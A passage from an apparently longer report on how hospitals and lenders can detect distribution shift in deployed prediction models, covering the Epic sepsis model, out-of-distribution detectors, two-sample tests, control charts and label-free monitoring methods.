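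Such lists have two problems. The first is length, since the sepsis model's list would have 66 entries. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments in which about 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how the model worked were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information. The second problem is that hospitals tend to attach explanations to alerts. The lost lactate value lowered the patient's score, so no alert fired and the doctor had no explanation to open.

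A list of the model's input values does not help the doctor catch an error in an input they share. If the chart shows an oxygen saturation of 94%, the list will also show 94%, and the doctor will find out that the true figure is 86% only if she orders the blood test.

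## Shifts that do show in a single case

Some changes are easier to see than a biased oximeter. If a column of temperatures in Celsius contains a 98, that one record shows that something upstream has changed. A doctor can also recognize a failing model if she understands why it fails. Suppose a feverish patient with a positive coronavirus test set off a sepsis alert in April 2020. A doctor who knew that the virus explained the fever could expect, from that one case, that the next such patient would set off a false alert too.

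Finlayson and colleagues rely on this ability. They say clinicians should note when they disagree with a model and often consider whether their practice is unusual or has recently changed. They also say hospitals should have AI governance teams that monitor the models, make it easy to report a concern and tell the person who reported it what happened next.

Their letter lists 14 possible causes of shift and what clinicians and the governance team should each look for. For about half of the causes, clinicians are asked to report a change in their surroundings, such as a new documentation template, a new way of coding diagnoses or an unexpected event like a pandemic, which they can do without looking at any predictions. For one cause, a single patient is enough, because the letter asks clinicians to report patients unlike those they usually see, such as visitors from another country. But for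 new treatments, changes in how common a disease is, and seasonal effects, it asks them to flag models that have begun to overpredict or underpredict risk, which is a pattern across many patients. For these three causes, it also asks the governance team to monitor the model's performance.

### Who noticed at Michigan

Finlayson and colleagues present Michigan's decision to switch off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 as a case of predictions disagreeing with clinicians' judgment. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) instead report, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, that nurses said there were too many alerts, and that the university paused them three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Karandeep Singh, who heads the hospital's AI committee and co-wrote both publications, said in the University of Michigan IHPI article that the nurses had found the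 level of alerts untenable. Front-line staff did notice first, as Finlayson and colleagues recommend, but they noticed the number of alerts, which nobody can see in a single alert.

Wong, Cao and colleagues counted alerts from the first version of the Epic model at 24 hospitals in four health systems. They counted a score of at least 6 as an alert, with at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in the hospitals | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
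|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Four weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

One week after the first case, the number of alerts had not risen, because hospitals were emptying as they canceled operations. Two weeks later, the total was 43% higher than it had been three weeks before the first case. Because there were fewer patients, the share with an alert had more than doubled, so a ward that still had 20 patients would have had about four alerts a day instead of two. By the method from the section on single outcomes, a change of that size takes about 45 daily patient checks to detect, or a little over two days on such a ward. The real time would be longer, since a patient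 who sets off an alert today will often do so again tomorrow, but still far shorter than the four months our ward doctor needed, because nobody has to wait for an outcome to count alerts. The nurses probably didn't need a written tally either, since each extra alert gave them more work.

Counting alerts could not show whether the model had become less accurate. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not evaluate accuracy, and they point out that the patients who remained in the hospitals were sicker on average. More than a quarter of patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in the first wave were transferred to intensive care or died, so even an accurate model might have raised more alerts. The letter treats the episode as a clear case of dataset shift, but the later study says only that shift could have caused the increase. The nurses had shown that the alerts were unmanageable, which was reason enough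 to pause them.

### How accurate the tool had been before

A separate study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), measured the same tool's accuracy at Michigan before the pandemic. It covered 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients, and 7% of the hospitalizations involved sepsis. The data ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). The model's AUC was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. It also missed about two thirds of the patients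 with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

Distribution shift explains at most part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset by when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of little clinical meaning. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the model on data from three health systems between 2013 and 2015, so differences in place and time may account for some of the rest. Epic replied that each hospital has to choose its own balance between missed cases and false alerts, and that in real-time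 use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

Epic's wording suggests that staff may not have been acting on the alerts during the study, so the study doesn't prove that clinicians overlooked a bad model. But people found the problem differently in the two Michigan episodes. Nurses noticed a large rise in alerts within weeks. Researchers had to determine the outcomes of more than 38,000 hospitalizations to learn that seven of every eight alerted patients did not have sepsis.

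The first version of the model stayed in use long after both studies. Wong, Currey and colleagues reported in their 2026 validation that more than 100 organizations still used it in August 2025, although the second version was more accurate at all four health systems they examined. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The first version's alerts there came a median of zero minutes before the onset of sepsis, so about half gave no advance warning. A doctor already treating a patient for sepsis can tell that an alert has come too late, but she needs many cases to learn that this is typical.

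### How much one case can reveal

A temperature of 98 is much more informative than a false alert because it has a higher likelihood ratio, which, as the section on single outcomes explains, measures how much more common an event becomes after a shift. If an event almost never happened before, seeing it once can be decisive. The next table compares some events from the report's examples. The shares in the first two rows are rough guesses.

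| What the reviewer sees in one case | Share of cases before the shift | Share after | How much it multiplies the odds of a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temperature of 98 in a Celsius column | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 | 50,000 |
| Thai characters in an answer to an English question | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 |
| A patient over 69 (older ward) | 24% | 50% | 2.0 |
| A model's answer that contradicts the reviewer on a case she feels sure about | 26% | 42% | 1.6 |
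| A default on a loan scored at 3% | 3% | 4.5% | 1.5 |
| A false sepsis alert | 70% | 85% | 1.2 |

A doctor who thought there was only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault in the temperature data should raise that to 98% after seeing that one value. The value is a *new kind of input*, as is an X-ray from a newly installed scanner or a child in an adult ward. The reviewer may not know how the change affects the model's accuracy, but she has good reason to ask.

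The Thai characters are an example of a faulty answer that the reviewer can recognize on the spot, without waiting for an outcome. With the same starting chance of 1 in 1,000, one such answer raises the chance of a shift only to 9%, and a second raises it to 91%. Such answers are weaker evidence of a shift when the ordinary model already makes the same mistake. For example, a doctor can often confirm within hours that an alert was false, but most alerts are false anyway.

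Disagreement, the signal Finlayson and colleagues emphasize most, ranks low in the table. Its row uses the earlier example of a reviewer who is right on 90% of the cases she feels sure about and a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. In that example, one disagreement is about as informative as one default. It would be much stronger evidence if the model had almost never contradicted her before, or if she also knew of a cause, as in the pandemic. But that knowledge comes from outside the case and doesn't tell her how much worse the model has become.

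In the remaining kind of shift, *every case looks ordinary although the mix has changed*. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* covers more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. It reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several health conditions and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other illnesses in sicker patients. If a hospital opened a cancer center, its doctors would see more cancer patients, each an ordinary case, and the model's accuracy could fall.

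### Software that looks for unusual cases

Out-of-distribution detection can spot new kinds of input for a reviewer. It scores each case by how familiar it looks and flags any that score below a threshold. Koch and colleagues call such methods a crucial part of any safety-critical system, though their paper is about what the methods miss.

The method they tested, ODIN, uses the model's own confidence. A model that recognizes handwritten digits, for example, divides 100% among the digits for each image and chooses the one with the largest share. A clear 7 might get 99%, while a shape the model has never seen might get 60% for its best guess. ODIN treats the largest share as a measure of familiarity. To widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images, it first changes each image very slightly to make the model more confident, and rescales the outputs with a setting called the *temperature*.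 An image passes as familiar if its largest share is above a threshold, which is set low enough for 95% of familiar images to pass.

The test with handwritten 5s, described earlier, compared a model trained without any 5s with one trained on all ten digits. Both recognized about 98% of the digits they had trained on, but ODIN's results for the two were very different.

| | AUC of the detector | Share of 5s flagged |
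|---|---|---|
| No 5s in training | 0.96 | 80% |
| All ten digits in training | 0.44 | 4% |

The AUC here is the chance that ODIN scores a random familiar image as more familiar than a random 5. At 0.96, it nearly always does. An AUC of 0.44 is slightly worse than guessing, so ODIN tended to score the 5s as a little more familiar than the usual mixture of digits. Koch and colleagues found the same pattern with other shifts and other detection methods.

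ODIN flags 80% of unseen digits and 5% of familiar images, so a flag is 16 times as likely on an unseen digit as on a familiar image. In the second test, a flag is slightly less likely after the shift than before it, so it is very weak evidence that nothing has changed.

Even with a ratio of 16, most flags can be wrong when unseen digits are rare. If one image in 100 shows an unseen digit and the rest show familiar ones, ODIN will flag an average of 0.8 unseen and about five familiar images per 100. Only about 14% of its flags are then correct, much like the sepsis alerts. A reviewer who opens the flagged images will soon see which digits are strange, but she may not be able to see what is strange about a medical image.

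#### Why a better detector would not help

ODIN missed the 5s in the second test because it examines one image at a time, and a more accurate detector that did the same would miss them too. Such a detector must give an image the same result whether it arrives among all ten digits or among thousands of 5s. Likewise, a detector that examines one patient at a time must give a 78-year-old the same result whether or not the patient is on the older ward.

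A detector's flags can become more frequent, but only within limits. Suppose that before the shift it flags a share *a* of all cases, and that no kind of case becomes more than *w* times as common. Afterwards it can flag at most

*w* × *a*

of all cases. On the older ward, patients over 69 go from 24.4% to 50%, so *w* is about 2. A detector that used to flag 5% of patients can then flag at most about 10%. To reach even that, it would have to spend all its flags on patients over 69 and flag a fifth of them at all times, including before anything had changed. Its designers would have had to guess in advance which group would grow. And the only sign of the shift would be that flags had become twice as common, which someone would have to notice by counting them.

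In the formula, the two kinds of shift differ in the size of *w*. If a group was rare in the validation data and became 1,000 times as common, *w* would be 1,000 and one patient from that group could be strong evidence of a change. If the group was absent from the validation data, *w* has no upper limit, as it did when ODIN flagged 80% of the 5s. Koch and colleagues note that a hospital could detect a change in age by monitoring patients' ages, but that often nobody has identified or measured the characteristics that matter for accuracy.

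### Checking one case with several models

Researchers have proposed a newer approach for radiology, *ensemble monitoring*, which runs several models on the same scan and warns the radiologist when they disagree. Unlike ODIN, it checks whether the answer is uncertain, so it can help with patients who look entirely ordinary.

Suppose that five models disagree about 30% of scans from patients over 69 and 10% of the others. If the share of older patients rises from 24.4% to 50%, the share of disputed scans rises from 15% to 20%. A radiologist who examines every disputed scan closely will catch some of the extra errors, and so protect some patients from the shift, without learning that the mix of patients has changed.

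The protection depends on the models making different mistakes. If five loan models all learned from years of low interest rates, they will all give the same outdated 4% after rates rise, and the officer may find that more reassuring than a 4% from one model.

In another approach, people judge kinds of cases in advance. Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, asked 240 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write rules for moderating online comments. Each worker searched for keywords, looked at how the model handled comments containing them, and decided whether to trust the model on such comments. When the model had been trained on similar comments, the rules made its toxic flags more accurate, and the model with rules beat both the model alone and simple keyword filters. When the model had been trained on different data, the rules still improved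 it, but not enough to beat the keyword filters. The workers saw several comments for each keyword, so they had more evidence than a reviewer who sees only one comment.

*Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) considers how to divide a fixed budget of human checks among many tasks when nobody knows how reliable the AI is on each. It proposes an algorithm that uses earlier checks to learn which tasks need more. The algorithm directs people to where the errors are, but only by combining the results of many checks.

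### Whether people adjust to unusual cases

A visible shift helps only if reviewers treat unusual cases differently from ordinary ones. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this with three prediction tasks. In two, participants read a short profile of a defendant and predicted either whether the defendant would break the terms of release before trial or whether they would commit another crime within two years. In the third, participants read a short online biography and chose the person's profession from five options.

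Liu and colleagues trained the AI only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26 for the two crime tasks, and only on biographies of at least 281 characters for the third. Younger defendants and shorter biographies were therefore unfamiliar to it. Each task had 1,296 participants from Mechanical Turk, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The researchers divided them into six groups, five with different kinds of AI help and one with none. The accuracy of the group without help appears in the table as "people alone".

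| Task | AI alone, familiar cases | AI alone, unfamiliar cases | People alone, familiar cases | People alone, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the terms of release | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Another crime within two years | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time in the crime tasks, so the AI was barely useful on young defendants. People's own accuracy also fell on those defendants, which limits how many of the AI's errors they could have corrected. On familiar cases, people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone in every task. On unfamiliar cases the gap narrowed, but no group did significantly better than the AI alone in any task.

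Participants did adjust in the crime tasks. Their answers matched the AI's less often on young defendants than on older ones, and they were less likely to go along with its mistakes. But in the profession task, their answers matched the AI's more often on the short biographies, where it was less accurate. Only three of the six groups saw the AI's predictions while judging these cases, so agreement in the other three measures only how often people and the AI gave the same answer.

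Agreement can also fall for reasons unrelated to any shift. In interviews before the main experiment, Liu and colleagues asked 15 people to think aloud as they worked. Participants tended to reject the AI's prediction when its explanation contradicted their intuition. One rejected the AI's link between drug offenses and breaking the terms of release because they considered drug offenses minor. Another thought the AI was wrong to associate violent offenses with lower risk, though the link may be real if people charged with serious crimes are more careful while awaiting trial. A governance team can learn little from such disagreements about whether the model has deteriorated.

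The cases in this experiment also didn't look strange. A 22-year-old defendant looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know that the training data included no one under 25. A case is novel relative to the model's training data, which a reviewer usually knows much less well than her own experience.

Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop! Understanding Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models*, studied the same question under covariate shift. According to Lai and colleagues, they found, surprisingly, that people relied on the model more on out-of-distribution cases, where it performed worse. Given this finding and the mixed results of Liu and colleagues, it is unsafe to assume that reviewers will become more careful on their own when a case is unfamiliar to the model.

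#### Warnings and endorsements

DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Warnings and Endorsements*, examined how people correct an AI's numerical predictions. They expected people to make similar adjustments for ordinary and unusual cases, even though the unusual ones need larger corrections.

Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in the hospital. Its predictions are one day too short for ordinary patients and five days too short for unusual ones. A doctor who adds three days to every prediction, the average of the two errors, will be wrong by two days each time. If she saw only one type of patient, she would need only one correction.

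In an online experiment by DiSorbo and colleagues, participants who saw a mixture of ordinary and unusual cases ended up, on average, 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who saw only one type. A second experiment added a warning when a case had values outside the normal range of the training data, or an endorsement when its values were typical. The warning reduced the distance from the best prediction by 35% on average, the endorsement by 28%, and both together by 49%. A third experiment found that the messages also worked for cases just outside the range of the training data.

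These are large improvements from a simple message. But if the 49% reduction applied to the first experiment's figures, people would still be about 25% to 40% further from the best prediction than those who saw only one type of case. The results also come from online prediction tasks, and a doctor who sees dozens of messages a day might pay less attention to another one.

A warning is easiest to provide when someone knows the limits of the training data. In the crime tasks, the software could have displayed a warning that the AI had never trained on defendants under 25. On the older ward, every patient's age is within the range the sepsis model was tested on, so no warning would appear. Each patient would get an endorsement instead, even though the model raises false alerts for about a third of patients over 69 who don't have sepsis.

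## Detecting shift by pooling many cases

No single record from the older ward shows that its patients are older than they used to be, but 20 records together usually do. People over 69 used to make up 24.4% of patients and now make up half. If the hospital compares the ages of its last 20 patients with those of 1,000 earlier ones, a standard statistical test will detect the change about three times in four. With 100 recent patients, the test will almost always detect it.

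### Comparing two samples

The test is a *two-sample test*, which checks whether two sets of cases could plausibly come from the same source. It has five steps:

1. Choose a *reference sample* from a time when the model worked well. Here it is 1,000 earlier patients, of whom 244 were over 69.
2. Take a *recent sample*, here the last 100 patients, of whom 50 were over 69.
3. Calculate a *statistic*, a number that grows as the samples become less alike. Here it is the difference between the two shares, 25.6 percentage points.
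4. Find out how large the statistic gets by chance. A computer mixes all 1,100 patients, deals them at random into groups of 1,000 and 100, and calculates the difference again. It does this thousands of times. The random groups differ by more than about nine points in only 5% of the shuffles, so nine points is the *threshold*.
5. Raise an alarm if the real difference exceeds the threshold.

The 5% is the *false-alarm rate*, which the hospital chooses in advance. Smaller samples vary more, so with 20 recent patients the threshold would be about 19 points.

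Other inputs need different statistics. For blood pressure, the hospital could use the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic*, which is the largest gap between the two samples in the share of patients below any given value.

Testing inputs one at a time has two drawbacks. First, the sepsis model has 66 inputs, and 66 tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms per round. The usual remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but each test is then less likely to detect a real shift. Second, the mix of patients can change while the distribution of each input stays the same. A hospital could have as many old patients and as many diabetic patients as before, but far more patients who are both.

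### Training a model to tell old cases from new ones

A *classifier-based test* compares whole cases. Analysts set aside part of each sample and use the rest to train a new model, the *domain classifier*, to predict whether a case comes from the reference sample or the recent one. This training needs no diagnoses. The domain classifier then scores the cases they set aside, and the test statistic is the difference between the average scores of the two sets. If the two samples come from the same source, there is no real difference for the classifier to learn, so the averages differ only by chance. Analysts find the threshold by shuffling, as before.

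Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tried this on 130,486 photographs of the retina from 31,805 patients in California. Doctors use these to screen people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness. They trained one model to grade the disease, then simulated shifts by taking all the recent images from a single group that was already in the reference data. As on the older ward, each image on its own could have come from the reference data. The domain classifier had 1,000 training images from each sample, and the false-alarm rate was 5%.

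| All recent images show | Shifts detected with 10 test images | With 50 | With 100 | With 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other conditions, such as cataract | 36% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Retinas in photographs of only adequate quality | 14% | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| Women | 6% | 4% | 8% | 4% |

With ten images, the test detected a drop in image quality only 14% of the time, not much above its 5% false-alarm rate. Detection of the shift to women stayed at the false-alarm rate until the domain classifier had 30,000 training images from each sample. It then detected 79% of these shifts with 500 test images. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, so no doctor could have noticed this shift by looking at the images, however many she saw.

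A doctor who grades 20 images a day would need 11 weeks to collect the 1,100 recent images used for the 81% figure, and about six years to collect the 30,500 used for the 79% figure. A screening program with 50 such doctors would collect 1,100 images in a little over a day.

Real shifts are usually weaker than these, because a clinic's patients seldom all come from one group. When the researchers only made low-quality images more common, the test detected fewer of the milder shifts. It did best with photographs too poor to interpret, which were missing from the reference data. For those, 100 training images and about 50 test images from each sample were enough.

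The lack of an alarm may also mean that the domain classifier is too weak. When Koch and colleagues replaced their large neural network with a small one, detection of the quality shift with 100 test images fell from 81% to 6%. A simpler alternative applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to the grading model's outputs and needs no recent images for training. It detected a shift to patients with other conditions as well as the domain classifier did, probably because their images changed the model's predictions, but it missed a shift to only Latin American patients, who already made up 69% of the data.

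### Control charts

If a hospital ran a two-sample test every week with a 5% false-alarm rate, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. For repeated checks, Feng and colleagues recommend *control charts*, which factories have long used to monitor production. A control chart plots a statistic over time, with limits that mark its normal range. The aim is to separate *common-cause variation*, the errors a sound model always makes, from *special-cause variation*, which comes from an unexpected change.

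The simplest kind, the *Shewhart chart*, compares each new value with fixed limits, often three standard deviations from the average. Suppose 9% of patients normally have a sepsis alert on any one day. A ward with 20 patients would average 1.8 alerts a day, and its chart would raise an alarm at six. If alerts on different days were independent, the ward would get a false alarm about once every five months. If the share of patients with alerts then rose to 13%, the chart would take 27 days on average to raise an alarm. A hospital with 500 patients would normally average 45 alerts a day, and its chart would raise an alarm at 65. The same rise would bring its average to 65 alerts a day, so the chart would raise an alarm within about two days.

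Shewhart charts suit sudden, isolated faults. For a lasting change, analysts use charts that accumulate evidence, such as the CUSUM procedure described earlier or the *exponentially weighted moving average*. Each day's average might be 20% of that day's figure plus 80% of the previous day's average, so old data gradually lose their influence. Charts can also allow for known causes of variation. If sepsis is more common in winter, the hospital plots the difference between the actual number and the number it expects for that month.

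Feng and colleagues simulated a model that forecasts a patient's blood pressure a few minutes ahead. After 30 patients, they changed the relation between the inputs and the later blood pressure. A CUSUM chart of the forecast errors raised an alarm five patients later. The change was large, and the outcome of each forecast was available almost immediately.

Our bank has to wait much longer. By the earlier estimate, an officer who makes 100 loans a year at a stated risk of 3% needs nine years to collect the 890 outcomes that would reveal a rise to 4.5%. Fifty officers who pool their records make that many loans in about nine weeks, but each loan runs for two years, so the bank detects the shift about 26 months after it happens. By then it has approved some 10,900 loans at the outdated risk, and about 160 more borrowers will default than it planned for. Ten times as many officers would shorten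 the wait by only about two months.

### Monitoring without outcomes

To shorten that wait, the bank could monitor the applicants' files and the model's scores, which it has immediately. How much these reveal about accuracy depends on what the bank assumes. Suppose that interest rates rise, the files don't record the rate, and the same kinds of people keep applying. The files and scores then look the same as before, as does every statistic calculated from them, so no test can detect this concept drift without outcomes, even with a million files.

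If only the mix of cases has changed, the bank or hospital can estimate the model's current accuracy from old outcomes. On the older ward, patients over 69 have become about twice as common, so the hospital can count each old case of a patient over 69 about twice, count the others correspondingly less, and recalculate the model's specificity. This gives 80.6%, the figure in the earlier table. This method, called *importance weighting*, assumes that the risk and alert rate for patients of a given age haven't changed.

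#### When the records have changed instead

That assumption fails if the patients are the same but the records have changed. An analyst at the hospital whose software replaced lost lactate results with a normal value might conclude that the ward had healthier patients. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, measured the harm from such a mistake. Their model predicted which subscribers would leave a music-streaming service. In one simulation users listened less, and in another a fault in the data pipeline recorded no listening for half the users, though they listened as before.

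The researchers then estimated the model's *F1 score* under three assumptions. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value into a number between 0 and 1. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true score.

| What really happened | Error if analysts assume no change | Error if they assume that users changed | Error if they assume that records changed |
|---|---|---|---|
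| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The pipeline lost listening data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

A wrong assumption made the estimate worse than no estimate at all. When both changes happened together, either assumption did harm.

Leest and colleagues reproduce both the data faults and the change in population on old cases with known outcomes. If 60% of ages are now missing, they delete the same share of ages from the old data and fill the gaps as the live software does. They then weight the old cases to match the current population, using only inputs the fault has not affected, run the model and count its errors. To estimate how much repairing one fault would help, they repeat the process without that fault.

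They tested the method on several datasets, including one of loans from the lender LendingClub. When some of the loan data were missing, an analyst who assumed no change misjudged the model's accuracy by an average of 6.7 percentage points. Importance weighting reduced this to 1.8 points, and the combined method to 1.5. For the F1 score, however, assuming no change gave the smallest error, 2.9 points against 3.4 for the combined method. They simulated all the faults and, in the main experiments, assumed that engineers had already found each one, although finding the fault at SystmOne took up to seven years.

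#### Disagreement between models

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a test that should ignore harmless shifts. The idea is that many slightly different models can fit the same training data. These models tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree on the kinds of cases where the training data did not determine the answer, and the deployed model is also more likely to be wrong on those cases.

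The D3M method gives the model a last layer that represents a range of alternative predictions. Before deployment, analysts draw a batch of familiar cases, sample many alternative sets of predictions for it, and record the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's own predictions. They repeat this with many batches to find the normal range. After deployment, they do the same with a batch of new cases and raise an alarm if the disagreement rate is higher than in 90% of the normal batches.

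D3M was tested on three datasets where a known shift had made a model worse. On images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals, it detected the deterioration 89% of the time with ten images and 99% with 50. On everyday photographs, the rates were 40% and 74%. On heart-disease records from different hospitals, they were 38% with ten patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50. The heart-disease results varied so much between runs (by 33 points with 50 patients) that the drop at 20 may be due to chance. A classifier-based test detected the deterioration 98% of the time with 50 heart patients.

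One doctor might see 10 to 50 cases in a few weeks. She could collect a batch of that size herself, but she would still need software to measure the disagreement.

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. When they applied the model to patients from later years, its accuracy barely changed and D3M raised few false alarms. When they instead trained the model only on adults aged 18 to 52 and applied it to older patients, its accuracy fell and D3M detected the change. D3M's mathematical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions about the shift.

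#### A few true outcomes

If a hospital can find out the true outcomes of a few cases, it can do without many of these assumptions. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label cases with unknown outcomes, and a small sample of true outcomes to correct that model's mistakes.

Suppose the second model checks the sepsis model's predictions against 1,000 patients' charts and marks 20% of them wrong. Doctors carefully examine 50 other charts, chosen at random, and find that the sepsis model was wrong about 13, or 26%. The second model marked only 11 of those 50 wrong, or 22%, so it underestimates the error rate by four points. Adding four points to the original 20% gives a corrected estimate of 24% for the 1,000 charts. The correction is right on average however bad the second model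 is, though a bad one makes the estimate less precise.

The monitor tracks the average error rate since deployment and raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that this average has risen by more than a chosen tolerance. In one experiment, researchers gradually added noise to images and received one true label and 15 unlabeled images at each step. The rise in the average error rate exceeded the tolerance at step 600. The method that combined both kinds of data raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a method that used only the true labels. A method without any true labels raised no alarm. In a test with a language model that answered questions, the combined method raised an alarm 220 steps after the tolerance was exceeded, compared with 250 steps for true labels alone.

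These savings are modest, and the default settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, compared with 5% in most of the examples above. Averaging over the whole period since deployment also lets a long run of good results delay the alarm, whereas a CUSUM chart resets.

Zhang and colleagues call the guarantee against false alarms assumption-free, but it requires the cases with true labels to be a random sample of current cases. If doctors examined only patients with alerts, the sample would not show how often the model misses sepsis. The method would not help the bank much either, since the bank cannot yet know whether today's borrowers will repay.

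### Harmless alarms and hidden failures

An alarm from a two-sample test means only that the cases have changed. In the retina study, the grading model's sensitivity to disease that needs a specialist's attention was 66% overall. On photographs of adequate quality, sensitivity was also 66% and specificity was only a point lower than overall, so a shift to such photographs would have done little damage, though the test detected it every time with 500 images. On patients with other conditions, sensitivity rose to 82% while specificity fell by two points. On white patients, sensitivity was only 54%. The test would raise the same kind of alarm for all three shifts. Koch and colleagues therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, and they say that many shifts will need no correction.

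Large samples make this problem worse. With 100,000 patients in each sample, a two-sample test would raise an alarm if the share of patients over 69 rose from 24.4% to 25%. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a position paper on medical AI, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose one test for whether the data have changed and another for whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance that doctors consider clinically important. They acknowledge that the second test needs outcomes.

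Leest and colleagues report that engineers commonly use changes in inputs as a sign of declining performance, although the two correlate only weakly. In one week of their 12-week simulation of the streaming service, a fault removed many users' profile data, but repairing it would have improved the predictions very little. A changed payment code mattered more. In another week, performance fell sharply as the share of users who left almost doubled. Their method missed the fall, and the true outcomes arrived only after 37 days.

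Pooling more cases makes detection slower if most of them come from places where nothing has changed, because the average can hide a failing group. Suppose the bank's 50 officers work in five regions, and the default risk of loans scored at 3% rises to 4.5% in only one region. Across the whole bank, the rate rises to 3.3%. By the method from the section on single outcomes, the bank would need about 20,000 completed loans to detect this, which would take four years. The ten officers in the affected region would need only 890 of their own loans, which they would have in 11 months.

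The bank could monitor each region separately. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, it would have to allow each region only 1%, so it would need about 1,370 loans from the affected region to detect the shift. Collecting them would take 16 months, still far less than four years. But the bank has to know how to divide the loans. If the shift affected self-employed borrowers in every region, the regional charts would dilute it too.

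Some groups are too small to monitor separately. The lowest sensitivity in the retina study was 50%, for Native American patients, who supplied 261 of the 26,150 test images. Judging by the accuracy figures, only about 45 of these images showed disease that needed attention, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points. This sample is too small to establish whether the model performs worse for these patients than for white patients.

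### Hospitals with few cases

A small hospital can take months to detect a shift even when it pools all its cases. Suppose it takes ten chest X-rays a day and its AI software normally reports a rare finding, such as a collapsed lung, on one in 200. If that rate doubled, the hospital would need about 1,600 X-rays, or more than five months, to notice. Ten such hospitals that shared their counts would need about 16 days.

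Hospitals may be unable or unwilling to share patients' images, but they can share counts. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a *federated* system, in which each site processes its own data and sends only summaries to a central dashboard. They tested it at two British National Health Service trusts, each of which runs several hospitals. They ran two commercial programs for reading chest X-rays on old images, as though the programs were in routine use.

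The system monitored three things, none of which required a confirmed diagnosis:

- **The images.** A neural network turned each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a statistical test flagged images far from the average. It flagged a small proportion, mostly because of quality problems that staff could correct.
- **The programs' findings.** For each kind of finding, a CUSUM chart compared how often the program reported it with how often the researchers expected it, given the patients' age and sex. It was designed to detect a doubling or halving of the odds. Most findings remained stable.
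- **Agreement between staff and software.** Four readers at each trust accepted or rejected the programs' results in ten sessions over three months. Agreement remained stable at one trust and rose at the other.

Luis and colleagues suggest that readers at the second trust were becoming too willing to accept the software's answers, a tendency called *automation bias*. Without diagnoses to compare, we cannot tell from the rise in agreement whether the readers had become less careful or had learned when the software was right. Anyone who took agreement as a measure of accuracy would see the rise as an improvement.

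The study shows that such a system can run inside hospitals, but both trusts are large, so it offers little evidence about small hospitals. Results for the images and the programs' findings come from only one trust, because the system deleted the other's raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it. At least one author is affiliated with Newton's Tree, the company behind the monitoring platform.

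Sharing counts would help small hospitals most with shifts that affect them all, such as a software update or a new virus. If one of the ten hospitals bought a new scanner, the extra findings from that scanner would be diluted among the X-rays of the other nine, like the defaults in the bank's one bad region. That hospital's staff would do better to note the date of the purchase and compare their own X-rays from before and after it.

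## What this means for rules that rely on human review

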